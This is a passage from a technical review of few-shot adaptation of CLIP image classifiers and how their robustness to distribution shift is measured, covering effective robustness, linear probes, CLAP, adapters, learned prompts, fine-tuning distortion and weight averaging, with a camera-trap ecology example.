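Measured against the usual line, zero-shot CLIP is far more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this advantage comes from using ImageNet as the only ID test set. ImageNet is in distribution for a network trained on it, but not for a CLIP model trained on images and captions from the web. The CLIP model therefore has relatively low ID accuracy, which lowers its expected OOD accuracy and raises $\rho$.

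They showed that the bias can go in either direction. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a collection of image-text pairs, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet, while the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

Their remedy is to control for both ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$, by fitting a plane in place of a line:

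$$\beta(x,y)=\sigma\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

They fitted it to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs or on mixtures of the two. To make the second ID test set, they held out LAION images and labelled them automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. These were the results:

| | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on ImageNet-R | 0.22 | 0.98 |
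| $R^2$ on ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Average $\rho$ of LAION models | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Average $\rho$ of ImageNet models | −5.05 | −0.02 |

Some models kept the advantage. Two larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded still had a $\rho$ of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. Models that averaged the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights kept 4.7 points over four test sets. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the averaged models, because the training distribution of such a model is unclear.

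The method needs a test set from each model's training data, which seriously limits its use in practice. OpenAI has not released the training data for the original CLIP, the model used in most few-shot studies.

The second test set is drawn from LAION, which contains millions of sketches and other renditions, so accuracy on it partly measures skill with renditions. Controlling for that accuracy therefore removes some of the advantage CLIP gets from having seen renditions in training. This fits the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that CLIP is much less robust to renditions when pre-trained without them. Both studies explain CLIP's high OOD accuracy by its training data, but the accuracy is just as high whatever its source, so CLIP is still a better choice for classifying sketches than a network trained on ImageNet alone.

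No one seems to have rebutted the argument directly. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, acknowledge it but keep ImageNet as the reference because most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust to shifts from ImageNet than the alternatives are. They are choosing to measure robustness to those shifts, which is reasonable for few-shot work, where the ID test set should match the support set.

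Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, accept that a single line fails to relate in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, but object that the remedy takes several evaluations. Across 75 vision and vision-language models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 well ($R^2=0.96$) but barely predicted it on ImageNet-Sketch (0.08), ImageNet-R (0.02) or ImageNet-A (0.01). They propose measuring how bad a model's in-distribution mistakes are. For each misclassified image, they find the lowest category in a class hierarchy that contains both the right and the predicted class, and measure how far the right class lies below it. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a lion.

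The average of this distance predicted OOD accuracy much better on the strong shifts, with $R^2$ of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.70 on the same three sets, but worse on ImageNetV2 (0.34). Species are already classified in a hierarchy, so an ecologist could easily compute the distance. However, the study compared existing pre-trained models, and the measure may not rank several adaptations of one model equally well.

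### Averages, worst domains and rare classes

Average accuracy can hide failure in one domain, and ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, is an extreme case. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third. A classifier that used colour alone would average 60% accuracy but get only 10% in the third domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the third. For this reason, the main score on the satellite dataset FMoW is accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst.

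The worst score is noisy, however, and tends to fall as the number of domains grows. Suppose a model is 70% accurate at each of twenty new traps, and the ecologist labels thirty photographs from each. The lowest of the twenty measured scores would be near 54% by chance alone. Grouping traps by habitat, so that each group has several hundred photographs, makes the worst-group score less affected by chance.

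It can be useful to divide a test set by visual feature as well as by domain. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares a model's accuracy on images that have a particular feature to the accuracy its overall score would predict. CLIP models did better than other ImageNet models on six of ten features, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, which are both common in camera-trap photographs.

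With unbalanced data, ordinary accuracy mostly reflects the common classes. Average per-class accuracy gives each of the $K$ classes the same weight:

$$A_{\text{class}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[f(x)=k\mid y=k].$$

By this measure, the earlier model that recognised 90% of deer and 50% of bobcats scores 70% at every site. However, rare species make the measure noisier. If one of thirty species has only five test photographs, the result on one of those photographs changes the average by two thirds of a percentage point. Ordinary accuracy better estimates how many photographs someone will have to correct by hand, so both are worth reporting.

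The mismatch between ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R's 200 can distort $\rho$ badly. Zero-shot CLIP got 73.99% on ImageNet-R. Suppose its ID accuracy on the same 200 classes is 85%, and the assumed line above describes 200-class accuracies. Then $\rho$ is 18 points, but using the 1,000-class accuracy of 66.75% instead would give 43. The worked example above is simplified because it compares an average over four test sets with one 1,000-class accuracy. A proper calculation fits a separate line for each test set.

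### The minimum report

Few-shot studies often draw hundreds of small tasks from one dataset, reusing the same images, which can make their confidence intervals misleadingly narrow. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that these intervals cover only the random choice of tasks, as if the dataset were fixed. On a texture dataset with 840 test images, a classifier on CLIP's features got 79.6% ± 0.5 over 600 overlapping tasks. When no image appeared in more than one task, the margin grew to ± 4.5. On traffic signs, one method was significantly worse than another by the usual intervals but significantly better in a paired test.

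A study of few-shot robustness should report at least the following:

- The accuracy of the same pre-trained model as a zero-shot classifier, on every test set, with the prompts and class names used. Without it, nobody can compute $\tau$ or tell whether adaptation helped.
- ID and OOD accuracy for each test set separately, on matching classes. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one fine-tuning method, FLYP, averaged 1.1 points above the zero-shot classifier on the four ImageNet variants at sixteen shots. It gained 4.6 points on ImageNetV2 and lost 1.8 on ImageNet-A. Data with several domains also need the worst domain, and unbalanced data need per-class accuracy.
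- Both accuracies at several numbers of shots, starting from zero. From four to sixteen shots, FLYP's ID accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.3% while its average OOD accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.2%. A result at sixteen shots alone would not reveal that more labels were making it worse on shifted images.
- Intervals for the accuracies and for the paired differences between methods, with a statement of what varied: the support images, the training seed, the test images or the test locations.
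- For any value of $\rho$, the ID test set, the standard models behind the line, and its $w$, $b$ and $R^2$. A study that can't supply these can leave $\rho$ out, since the accuracies let others compute it later.

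## Adapting with the image encoder frozen: linear heads, adapters and learned prompts

Linear heads, adapters and learned prompts adapt CLIP with the least compute and leave its image encoder's weights unchanged. The encoder therefore keeps what it learned in pre-training about sketches, night photographs and other images missing from the support set. Adaptation can still greatly reduce OOD accuracy, because a prediction also depends on the vector that represents each class.

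### Linear probes and their starting weights

A linear probe learns a vector $w_k$ for each class and uses it in place of CLIP's text vector $t_k$. Let $v_i$ be the features of support image $i$ and $y_i$ its class. Training minimises the cross-entropy over the $M$ support images:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\ln p_{i,y_i},\qquad p_{i,k}=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot w_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot w_j/\tau}}.$$

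Radford and colleagues trained probes on the features of their best CLIP model, using 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per ImageNet class. The 16-shot probe matched the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but was clearly less accurate than it on shifted images. Labelling more images raised OOD accuracy, but by less than expected from the gain in ID accuracy, so effective robustness fell, and it was almost zero for a probe trained on all of ImageNet. That probe was more accurate than the zero-shot classifier on ImageNetV2, but less accurate by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

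Those probes learned from images without using the class names. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* compares heads that start from random vectors with heads that start from CLIP's text vectors. The third head in this table, CLAP, also starts from the text vectors but has a penalty for moving away from them. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy over its four usual variants, with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The zero-shot classifier got 68.71% and 57.17%.

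| Head | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 56.58 / 36.77 | 62.95 / 40.41 | 67.40 / 42.71 |
| Text start | 68.49 / 54.24 | 69.73 / 53.65 | 71.53 / 51.71 |
| Text start with penalty (CLAP) | 71.75 / 59.21 | 73.38 / 60.04 | 74.40 / 60.64 |

With 32 shots, the random-start head nearly matched the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but was 14 points behind it on the variants. Starting from text added 13 points of OOD accuracy at sixteen shots. But the unpenalised text-start head was still below the zero-shot classifier on the variants, and more labels made it worse there. (Its ImageNetV2 accuracy at 32 shots looks too low to be right, but its accuracy on the other three variants fell too.)

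The gradient explains why the start matters so much. Each training step, with learning rate $\eta$, changes a class vector by

$$\Delta w_k=\frac{\eta}{\tau M}\sum_i(\mathbb 1[y_i=k]-p_{i,k})\,v_i,$$

which is a weighted sum of support features. If $w_k^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and $a_{ik}$ are the accumulated weights, then the score of a new image with features $v$ is, apart from rescaling,

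$$v\cdot w_k=v\cdot w_k^{(0)}+\sum_i a_{ik}\,(v\cdot v_i).$$

If the head's weights start out random, the first term is noise, so the head can recognise a sketch only by its resemblance to the support photographs. If they start as text embeddings of the class names, the first term is the zero-shot score, which already works fairly well on sketches. As training continues, the second term grows and the head relies more on the support photographs.

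Other details of the head matter too, especially with one label per class. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the text-start head averaged 61.28% over eleven datasets at one shot. Accuracy fell to 48.67% without rescaling the class vectors to unit length, 58.33% without CLIP's temperature, 57.72% without augmented copies of the support images, and 30.42% when the head started from random weights. The zero-shot classifier got 57.71%, so a carelessly built head can make adaptation look harmful even when the test data haven't shifted.

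### CLAP: a penalty set from the support images

CLAP, short for class-adaptive linear probe, minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\sum_k\lambda_k\lVert w_k-t_k\rVert^2 .$$

CLAP sets each penalty weight $\lambda_k$ to the average probability that the zero-shot classifier gives to the correct class on the support images of class $k$, so it doesn't need the validation images normally used to choose such weights. If CLIP gives the coyote support images a 0.9 probability of being coyotes on average, the penalty on the coyote vector has a weight of 0.9. For a species whose name CLIP associates only weakly with the photographs, the weight might be 0.05, and the vector can move much further.

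CLAP computes these weights once, before training. Updating them after every epoch instead lowered average four-shot accuracy from 69.13% to 63.83%, probably because the updates overfitted the support set. The experiments used the same learning rate and 300 epochs for every dataset, encoder and number of shots.

The penalised head and the unpenalised text-start head have the same features, starting point and training settings, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled. At sixteen shots, the penalty added 3.7 points on ImageNet and 6.4 on the variants.

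CLAP's gain over the zero-shot classifier is less certain. The zero-shot baseline in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* uses eight prompt templates and gets 68.71% on ImageNet, two points more than the usual single prompt. On all four variants, however, its accuracy is within 0.07 points of what other papers report for the single prompt. If the paper's figures for the variants come from the weaker single prompt, CLAP's OOD gain of 2.9 points is overstated.

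### Adapters and caches of support features

CLIP-Adapter keeps the text vectors fixed and changes the image features. It trains only a small two-layer network $h$, and adds the network's scaled output to the original features, giving $v'=v+\alpha h(v)$. TaskRes instead adds a learned correction $r_k$ to each text vector, giving $w_k=t_k+\alpha r_k$. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as training a linear head that starts from the text vectors, with $\alpha$ affecting only the step size.

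Tip-Adapter stores the features of all support images in a cache, along with their labels. A test image gets a higher score for a class if it resembles that class's support images:

$$\text{score}_k(v)=\frac{v\cdot t_k}{\tau}+\alpha\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}e^{-\beta(1-v\cdot v_i)} .$$

The first term is the zero-shot score. In the second, $\beta$ controls how quickly a support image's influence falls as its similarity to the test image decreases, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the cache. The basic version needs no training. A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, trains the stored features with the cross-entropy loss. For 16-shot ImageNet, these features are 16,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 8 million trainable parameters.

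A shift in background can make the cache favour the wrong class. Suppose an image of a coyote at a new trap has a similarity of 0.28 to the text "coyote" and 0.27 to "bobcat", so that its zero-shot scores at $\tau=0.01$ are 28 and 27. But the grass behind the coyote resembles the grass in the bobcat photographs, so the image has a similarity of 0.8 to each bobcat photograph and 0.7 to each coyote photograph. With sixteen photographs per class and $\alpha=\beta=1$, the cache adds $16e^{-0.2}=13.1$ to bobcat and $16e^{-0.3}=11.9$ to coyote. The totals are then 40.1 for bobcat and 39.9 for coyote, so the prediction is wrong. With one photograph per class, the cache would add only 0.82 and 0.74, and the prediction would stay correct.

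$\alpha$ has to suit both the number of shots and the dataset. With both settings fixed at 1 and a ResNet-50 encoder, the untrained version's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60.35% at one shot to 57.81% at sixteen. The official code searches for $\alpha$ between 1.17 and 7 on ImageNet and between 10 and 50 on the flower dataset, and it uses the ImageNet test images for the search.

Results for one method can therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points between papers. With fixed settings and a ViT-B/16 encoder, Tip-Adapter-F got 51.71% on ImageNet and averaged 35.58% on the variants. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.26% for the same method on ImageNet and figures that average 59.67% on the variants. CLIP-Adapter with a ResNet-50 encoder got 14.63% on ImageNet-Sketch with fixed settings, but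 35.68% in a comparison in *Beyond Class Tokens* (Zhuo, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The zero-shot classifier gets 33.33%, so CLIP-Adapter appears to raise accuracy by about 2 points or lower it by about 19, depending on the settings.

### Learned prompts

CoOp puts $M$ learned vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$ in front of each class name. With $g$ for the frozen text encoder, scaled to give vectors of unit length, the class vector becomes

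$$w_k=g(u_1,\dots,u_M,\text{name}_k).$$

CoOp is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a linear probe, but its only trainable parameters are the prompt vectors, which all classes share. It cannot change the text embedding for "coyote" independently of the one for "bobcat", so it has far less freedom than a linear head to fit individual photographs. The version compared below has about 2,000 trainable parameters, which corresponds to four vectors of 512 numbers, while a linear head for ImageNet has 512,000.

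CoCoOp makes the prompt depend on the image. A small network $h$ turns the image features into a vector and adds it to every prompt vector, so that

$$w_k(x)=g(u_1+h(v),\dots,u_M+h(v),\text{name}_k).$$

Training changes the prompt vectors and $h$, about 35,000 parameters in all. This is meant to let the prompt adjust to an unusual image instead of fitting the average support image. But the text encoder has to process every class name again for each image, which is a thousand texts per image on ImageNet.

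MaPLe puts learned vectors into several layers of both encoders. It learns the vectors for the text encoder and uses trainable linear maps to turn them into vectors for the image encoder, so the two sets change together. These maps account for most of its 3.5 million trainable parameters. The image encoder's weights stay fixed, but its output for a given photograph changes, which does not happen with CoOp or a linear probe.

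Several later methods add a penalty for departing from the zero-shot model. KgCoOp uses CoOp's prompts and minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K\lVert w_k-t_k\rVert^2,$$

where $t_k$ comes from a hand-written prompt. The penalty resembles CLAP's, but with one weight for all classes. PromptSRC has prompts in both encoders and penalises differences from the original CLIP in the image features, the text features and the class probabilities. It also averages the prompts from different stages of training.

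ManiPT, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, introduce, goes further. Besides penalising the angle between the new and the reference features, it adds the original features $z$ to the prompted features $h$ before classifying:

$$f=\frac{z+h}{\lVert z+h\rVert}.$$

Since $z$ and $h$ both have unit length, $f$ lies halfway between them. If the prompts rotate an image's features by 40 degrees, the final features move by only 20. ManiPT does the same with the text features, and its penalty pulls them towards a language model's descriptions of each class.

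Prompts can also take account of several source domains. In *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2026) extend CoOp by including both class names and domain names, such as "sketch", in the learned prompt. They train the prompt by minimising $L_{\text{class}}-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}$, which makes classes easy to tell apart and domains hard to tell apart. On Mini-DomainNet, which has four domains and 126 classes, they trained on sixteen images per class from each source domain. The best versions averaged 84.5% on the held-out domain, compared with 82.3% for CoOp. They give no zero-shot accuracy, so it is unclear whether either method improved on the unadapted model. The method would also be awkward to use with camera traps, because CLIP has no useful text vector for a domain name such as "trap 7".

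Heads train much faster than prompts because they need only stored features, whereas every step of prompt tuning runs the text encoder. In tests by Chen and colleagues, CoOp took 428 GPU-minutes on 16-shot ImageNet, while their own method, CAPEL, took 28. CAPEL starts from fifty descriptions of each class written by the language model GPT-3, trains a separate class vector from each description, and averages the scores.

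### Results on ImageNet and its variants

The table compares these methods after adaptation on 16-shot ImageNet, all with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Carnemolla, Giordano and colleagues (2026) compiled the zero-shot figures and those for CoOp, CoCoOp, KgCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC in *PERL*. Their method, also called PERL, trains a network of 6,000 parameters that repeatedly adds a new input vector to the upper layers of each encoder. TAC, a 2025 method, builds its prompts from information about the task as a whole.

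| Method | ImageNet | Average OOD | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, single prompt | 66.73 | 57.18 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 |
| CoOp | 71.51 | 59.28 | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 73.26 | 59.67 | 64.82 | 49.05 | 48.97 | 75.82 |
| CoCoOp | 71.02 | 59.91 | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 |
| PERL (2026) | 70.26 | 59.95 | 63.68 | 48.75 | 50.28 | 77.08 |
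| CLAP | 73.38 | 60.04 | 65.00 | 48.35 | 49.53 | 77.26 |
| KgCoOp | 71.20 | 60.12 | 64.10 | 48.97 | 50.69 | 76.70 |
| MaPLe | 70.72 | 60.28 | 64.07 | 49.15 | 50.90 | 76.98 |
| CAPEL (2025) | 73.73 | 60.62 | 65.22 | 49.38 | 50.80 | 77.09 |
| PromptSRC | 71.27 | 60.65 | 64.35 | 49.55 | 50.90 | 77.80 |
| TAC (2025) | 72.77 | 61.63 | 65.97 | 50.30 | 51.73 | 78.50 |
| ManiPT (2026) | 72.92 | 61.88 | 66.12 | 50.63 | 51.97 | 78.79 |

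Chen and colleagues print a higher average for CAPEL, 63.24%, because they include ImageNet itself.

The single-prompt zero-shot classifier, which every method in the table beats on every variant, is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues tested a zero-shot classifier with customised prompts that averaged 60.04% on the same four variants without any labelled images. CoOp, Tip-Adapter-F, CoCoOp and PERL score below that, CLAP equals it, and only TAC and ManiPT beat it by more than a point. ManiPT uses descriptions from a language model, so some of its lead may come from better text rather than the sixteen labelled images per class.

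The test sets on which methods gain most have changed over time. ImageNetV2, the mildest shift, accounted for 40% of CoOp's total OOD gain. PromptSRC is only 0.15 points better than CoOp on ImageNetV2 and slightly worse on ImageNet, but it is 1.6 points better on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.6 on ImageNet-R. One would expect this pattern from a penalty that preserves knowledge of renditions. ManiPT is between 1.0 and 1.8 points better than PromptSRC on all five test sets, which suggests a better classifier overall more than greater resistance to shift.

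CoOp's results suggest that learning more prompt vectors lowers OOD accuracy. The version Zhou and colleagues trained with sixteen vectors gained less than 0.7 points on each of the three stronger shifts, while the smaller version here gained 1.3 to 1.9 points.

The trained heads and caches have the highest ID accuracy, between 73.3% and 73.7%, but their OOD accuracy is similar to that of prompt methods that reach about 71% on ImageNet. Their effective robustness is therefore lower. CLAP is still a better choice than CoCoOp because it is 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNet and the two are almost equally accurate on the variants.

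### Are the gaps larger than the variation between draws?

None of these comparisons reports how much accuracy on the variants varies from one support set to another. The spread on ImageNet itself gives a rough idea. With a ResNet-50 encoder and sixteen shots, *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.18 points over three seeds for eleven methods. These are small because a 16-shot support set for ImageNet has 16,000 images. At one shot, CoOp's standard deviation was 1.03 points.

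If each method's average OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and comes from three independent draws, the 95% margin for the difference between two methods is about ±0.45 points. ManiPT's leads over CoOp (2.6 points) and PromptSRC (1.2) would easily exceed this margin, and CoCoOp's lead over CoOp (0.63) would just exceed it. CoCoOp, PERL, CLAP, KgCoOp and MaPLe span only 0.37 points, so they would be indistinguishable. TAC and ManiPT would also be indistinguishable from each other.

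Chen and colleagues report a much larger spread for CAPEL, ±1.1 points on 16-shot ImageNet, which is more than twice its 0.47-point lead over Tip-Adapter-F. It's unclear why the two papers' spreads differ so much. If the variants also had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the margin would grow to ±2.5 points, and almost every gap between adapted methods would fall within it. Shared support sets would reduce the margin, but these figures come from separate papers, which may also have tuned their methods differently. It is safest to conclude that penalties and better text help, and to treat the order of methods within half a point of each other as arbitrary.

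### Why staying near the zero-shot model helps, and when it doesn't

Support photographs contain useful information about a class, but also incidental details of the place and time. Yang and colleagues describe the change in features as the sum of a transferable part and a shortcut part, and argue that training with few labels enlarges the shortcut part. In their ablation, the penalty on angles raised accuracy on new classes from 64.15% to 76.50%. This supports their argument only indirectly, because the test used classes absent from the support set rather than shifted images of the same classes. CLAP's 6.4-point gain over the unpenalised head is better evidence for the case where the images shift.

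A simple calculation shows when a penalty should pay off. Let $d$ be the change to a class vector that would be ideal at new camera traps, and $e$ the error from having learned at one particular set of traps. Assume that $e$ averages zero over possible support sets. If the penalty shrinks the learned change $d+e$ by a factor $a$, the expected squared distance from the ideal vector is

$$(1-a)^2\lVert d\rVert^2+a^2\,\mathbb E\lVert e\rVert^2,\qquad\text{smallest at}\quad a^*=\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

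If $d$ is as long as the typical error $e$, $a^*$ is 0.5, and the best vector moves half as far as the support set suggests. If the zero-shot vector is poor and $d$ is three times as long as the typical error, $a^*$ is 0.9, and a strong penalty does harm. More photographs from the same ten traps reduce only part of $e$, because the backgrounds they share do not average out. Adding new traps reduces the error from those shared backgrounds.

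The ID results for CLAP with a ResNet-50 encoder and sixteen shots fit this pattern:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Random start | Text start | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.35 | 52.24 | 61.00 | 65.02 |
| Pet breeds | 82.86 | 71.63 | 86.27 | 88.51 |
| Food | 74.85 | 66.92 | 75.86 | 78.55 |
| Flowers | 65.94 | 92.73 | 95.82 | 94.21 |
| Aircraft models | 17.16 | 34.63 | 34.82 | 33.59 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 37.53 | 73.38 | 83.16 | 80.07 |

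The penalty raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.0 points on the first three datasets, where a text-start head improved little on the zero-shot classifier. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 points on the other three, where learning from the support images could help much more. On aircraft, even the text start gave almost no benefit, because CLIP barely connects the aircraft model names with the photographs. CLAP loosens its penalty for classes that the zero-shot classifier gets wrong, but evidently not enough on EuroSAT.

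The best choice also depends on the number of labelled images. On EuroSAT, CLAP was 3.6 points ahead of the unpenalised head at one shot, about equal at four and 1.9 points behind at eight. With one image per class, $e$ is so large that staying close to even a poor zero-shot vector helps.

None of these tests involves a shift. Where the zero-shot model is poor, a penalty might still help on shifted images, since some of what an unpenalised head learns from the support set won't carry over to them. The ImageNet comparisons can't show whether it does, because CLIP is already good at ImageNet's classes. Jeon and colleagues' camera-trap results suggest that the penalty's effect will vary from trap to trap, since adaptation helped most where the zero-shot classifier was weak and often did harm where it was strong.

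The ecologist can check this by fitting one head with CLAP's penalty and one without it, then comparing both with the zero-shot classifier on held-out traps. This takes little time, because a head for thirty species has about 15,000 parameters and trains on stored features. A penalty weight $\lambda_k$ near zero, like a low alignment score, suggests that CLIP does not connect the species' name with its photographs. Other names are then worth trying before training, because a better text vector improves both the starting point and the vector that the penalty pulls towards.

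## Fine-tuning the image encoder

If a frozen encoder turns photographs of two species into nearly the same features, a new head can do little to separate them. Fine-tuning can do more because it changes the encoder's weights, but it may also change how the encoder represents sketches, night photographs and other kinds of images missing from the support set.

Results on ImageNet seem to conflict. Fine-tuning CLIP on all 1.28 million training images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6%, but fine-tuning the same model on sixteen images per class raised its average accuracy on the four usual ImageNet variants.

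### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain such losses with a model of two linear layers, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$. The matrix $B$ plays the part of the encoder and turns an image $x$ into $k$ features. The head $v$ turns the features into a prediction. With one training image in each row of $X$ and the targets in $Y$, the loss is $\lVert XB^\top v-Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

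$$\nabla_B=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X.$$

Let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to every training image, so that $Xu=0$. Then $\nabla_B u=0$, and $Bu$ keeps its pre-trained value throughout training. The encoder therefore changes only in directions that the training images span. But the model uses the same head for all images, so a head fitted to the changed features no longer fits the unchanged ones.

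For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$. The encoder computes a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with pre-trained weights $(1,1)$. Multiplying the pre-trained feature by a head of $v=2$ gives the correct output for every image. The only training image is $(1,0)$, with target 2.

Linear probing gives $v=2$, which correctly predicts 2 for the new image $(0,1)$. Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes both $v$ and $b_1$ until $vb_1=2$. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2-b_1^2$ constant, here at $-1$, so training ends at $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$. The model fits the training image exactly, but $b_2$ is still 1, so it predicts 1.25 for $(0,1)$ instead of 2.

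Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. At every step of fine-tuning, the mean squared error on shifted images satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $\varphi$, defined by $\varphi^2=|(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2-(v_\star\cdot v_\star)^2|$, measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pre-trained features. The vector $w_\star$ is the ideal map from image to output. The largest angle between the directions the pre-trained features use and those missing from the training images is $\theta$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the shifted images extend in the direction where they extend least. With good features and a random head, the right side is usually positive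 throughout training, so stopping early does not help.

The bound disappears when $\varphi=0$, which suggests training the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the head reaches $v=2$ before $b_1$ can change. The training error is then zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove that this order gives no OOD error when the pre-trained features are perfect. When the features are imperfect, some error remains after the head is trained, so the encoder still changes, and they have no guarantee for that case.

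They tested the idea on real networks, with six training sets and ten shifted test sets:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even with the learning rate and stopping point chosen using the OOD test images, plain fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the probe. Fine-tuning beat the probe when the pre-trained features were weaker or the shift was very small, as the theory allows. On CIFAR-10.1, which imitates the original CIFAR-10 test set, fine-tuning got 92.3% and the probe 82.7%.

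The evidence that head-first training works is stronger than the evidence for exactly how it works. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not move features outside the span of the training images. But in a real network that had to recognise new kinds of animal within familiar groups, fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images almost as far as those of ID images, by an average of 0.0167 compared with 0.0188. Head-first training reduced these distances to 0.0009 for OOD images and 0.0011 for ID images.

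### Averaging old and new weights

CLIP's text vectors already provide a usable head, so fine-tuning can start from them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, do this and then average the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ with the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1=\theta_0+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0),$$

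so $\alpha$ is the share of the change that the model keeps. For a linear head, this gives the same scores as averaging the two models' outputs, and it shrinks the learned change much as a penalty does. For a whole encoder there is no such equivalence. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives accuracy no better than chance. It works here because one model started from the other, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them.

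These are results for a ViT-B/16 encoder fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, with the average taken over the four variants shown:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average OOD | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 64.4 | 69.9 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 80.1 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 78.7 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 46.0 | 73.9 |
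| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 54.9 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 36.7 | 65.6 |

The averaged model at $\alpha=0.5$ beats both of the models it combines on every test set. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value when nothing is known about the shift, and on average its accuracy was within about half a point of that at the best value. The best value depends on the shift. It was 0.7 for ImageNetV2 but between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Choosing $\alpha$ on ordinary ImageNet images would give about 0.7 and an average OOD accuracy of about 62%, more than two points lower than at 0.5. A few labelled images with a shift similar to that of the test data are a better guide, and trying another value requires no further training.

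Smaller support sets need a smaller $\alpha$. Wortsman and colleagues trained heads on one to fifty images per class from seven datasets. With one image per class, the best values of $\alpha$ kept the model close to the zero-shot model, and the best value rose with more images. This would be expected if a larger part of the learned change is error when labels are few.

The experiments with heads also suggest why averaging helps. The zero-shot model had a larger gap between its two highest class scores than the fine-tuned model on most of the shifted test sets, but a smaller gap on ImageNet itself. The combined scores therefore tended to follow whichever model was better on that kind of image.

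An image encoder without a text encoder has no zero-shot head to average with, so Singh and colleagues average the linear-probe model with the model fine-tuned from it.

*Model soups* (2022) averages several fine-tuned models with each other, instead of keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. With $N$ models,

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\theta_i .$$

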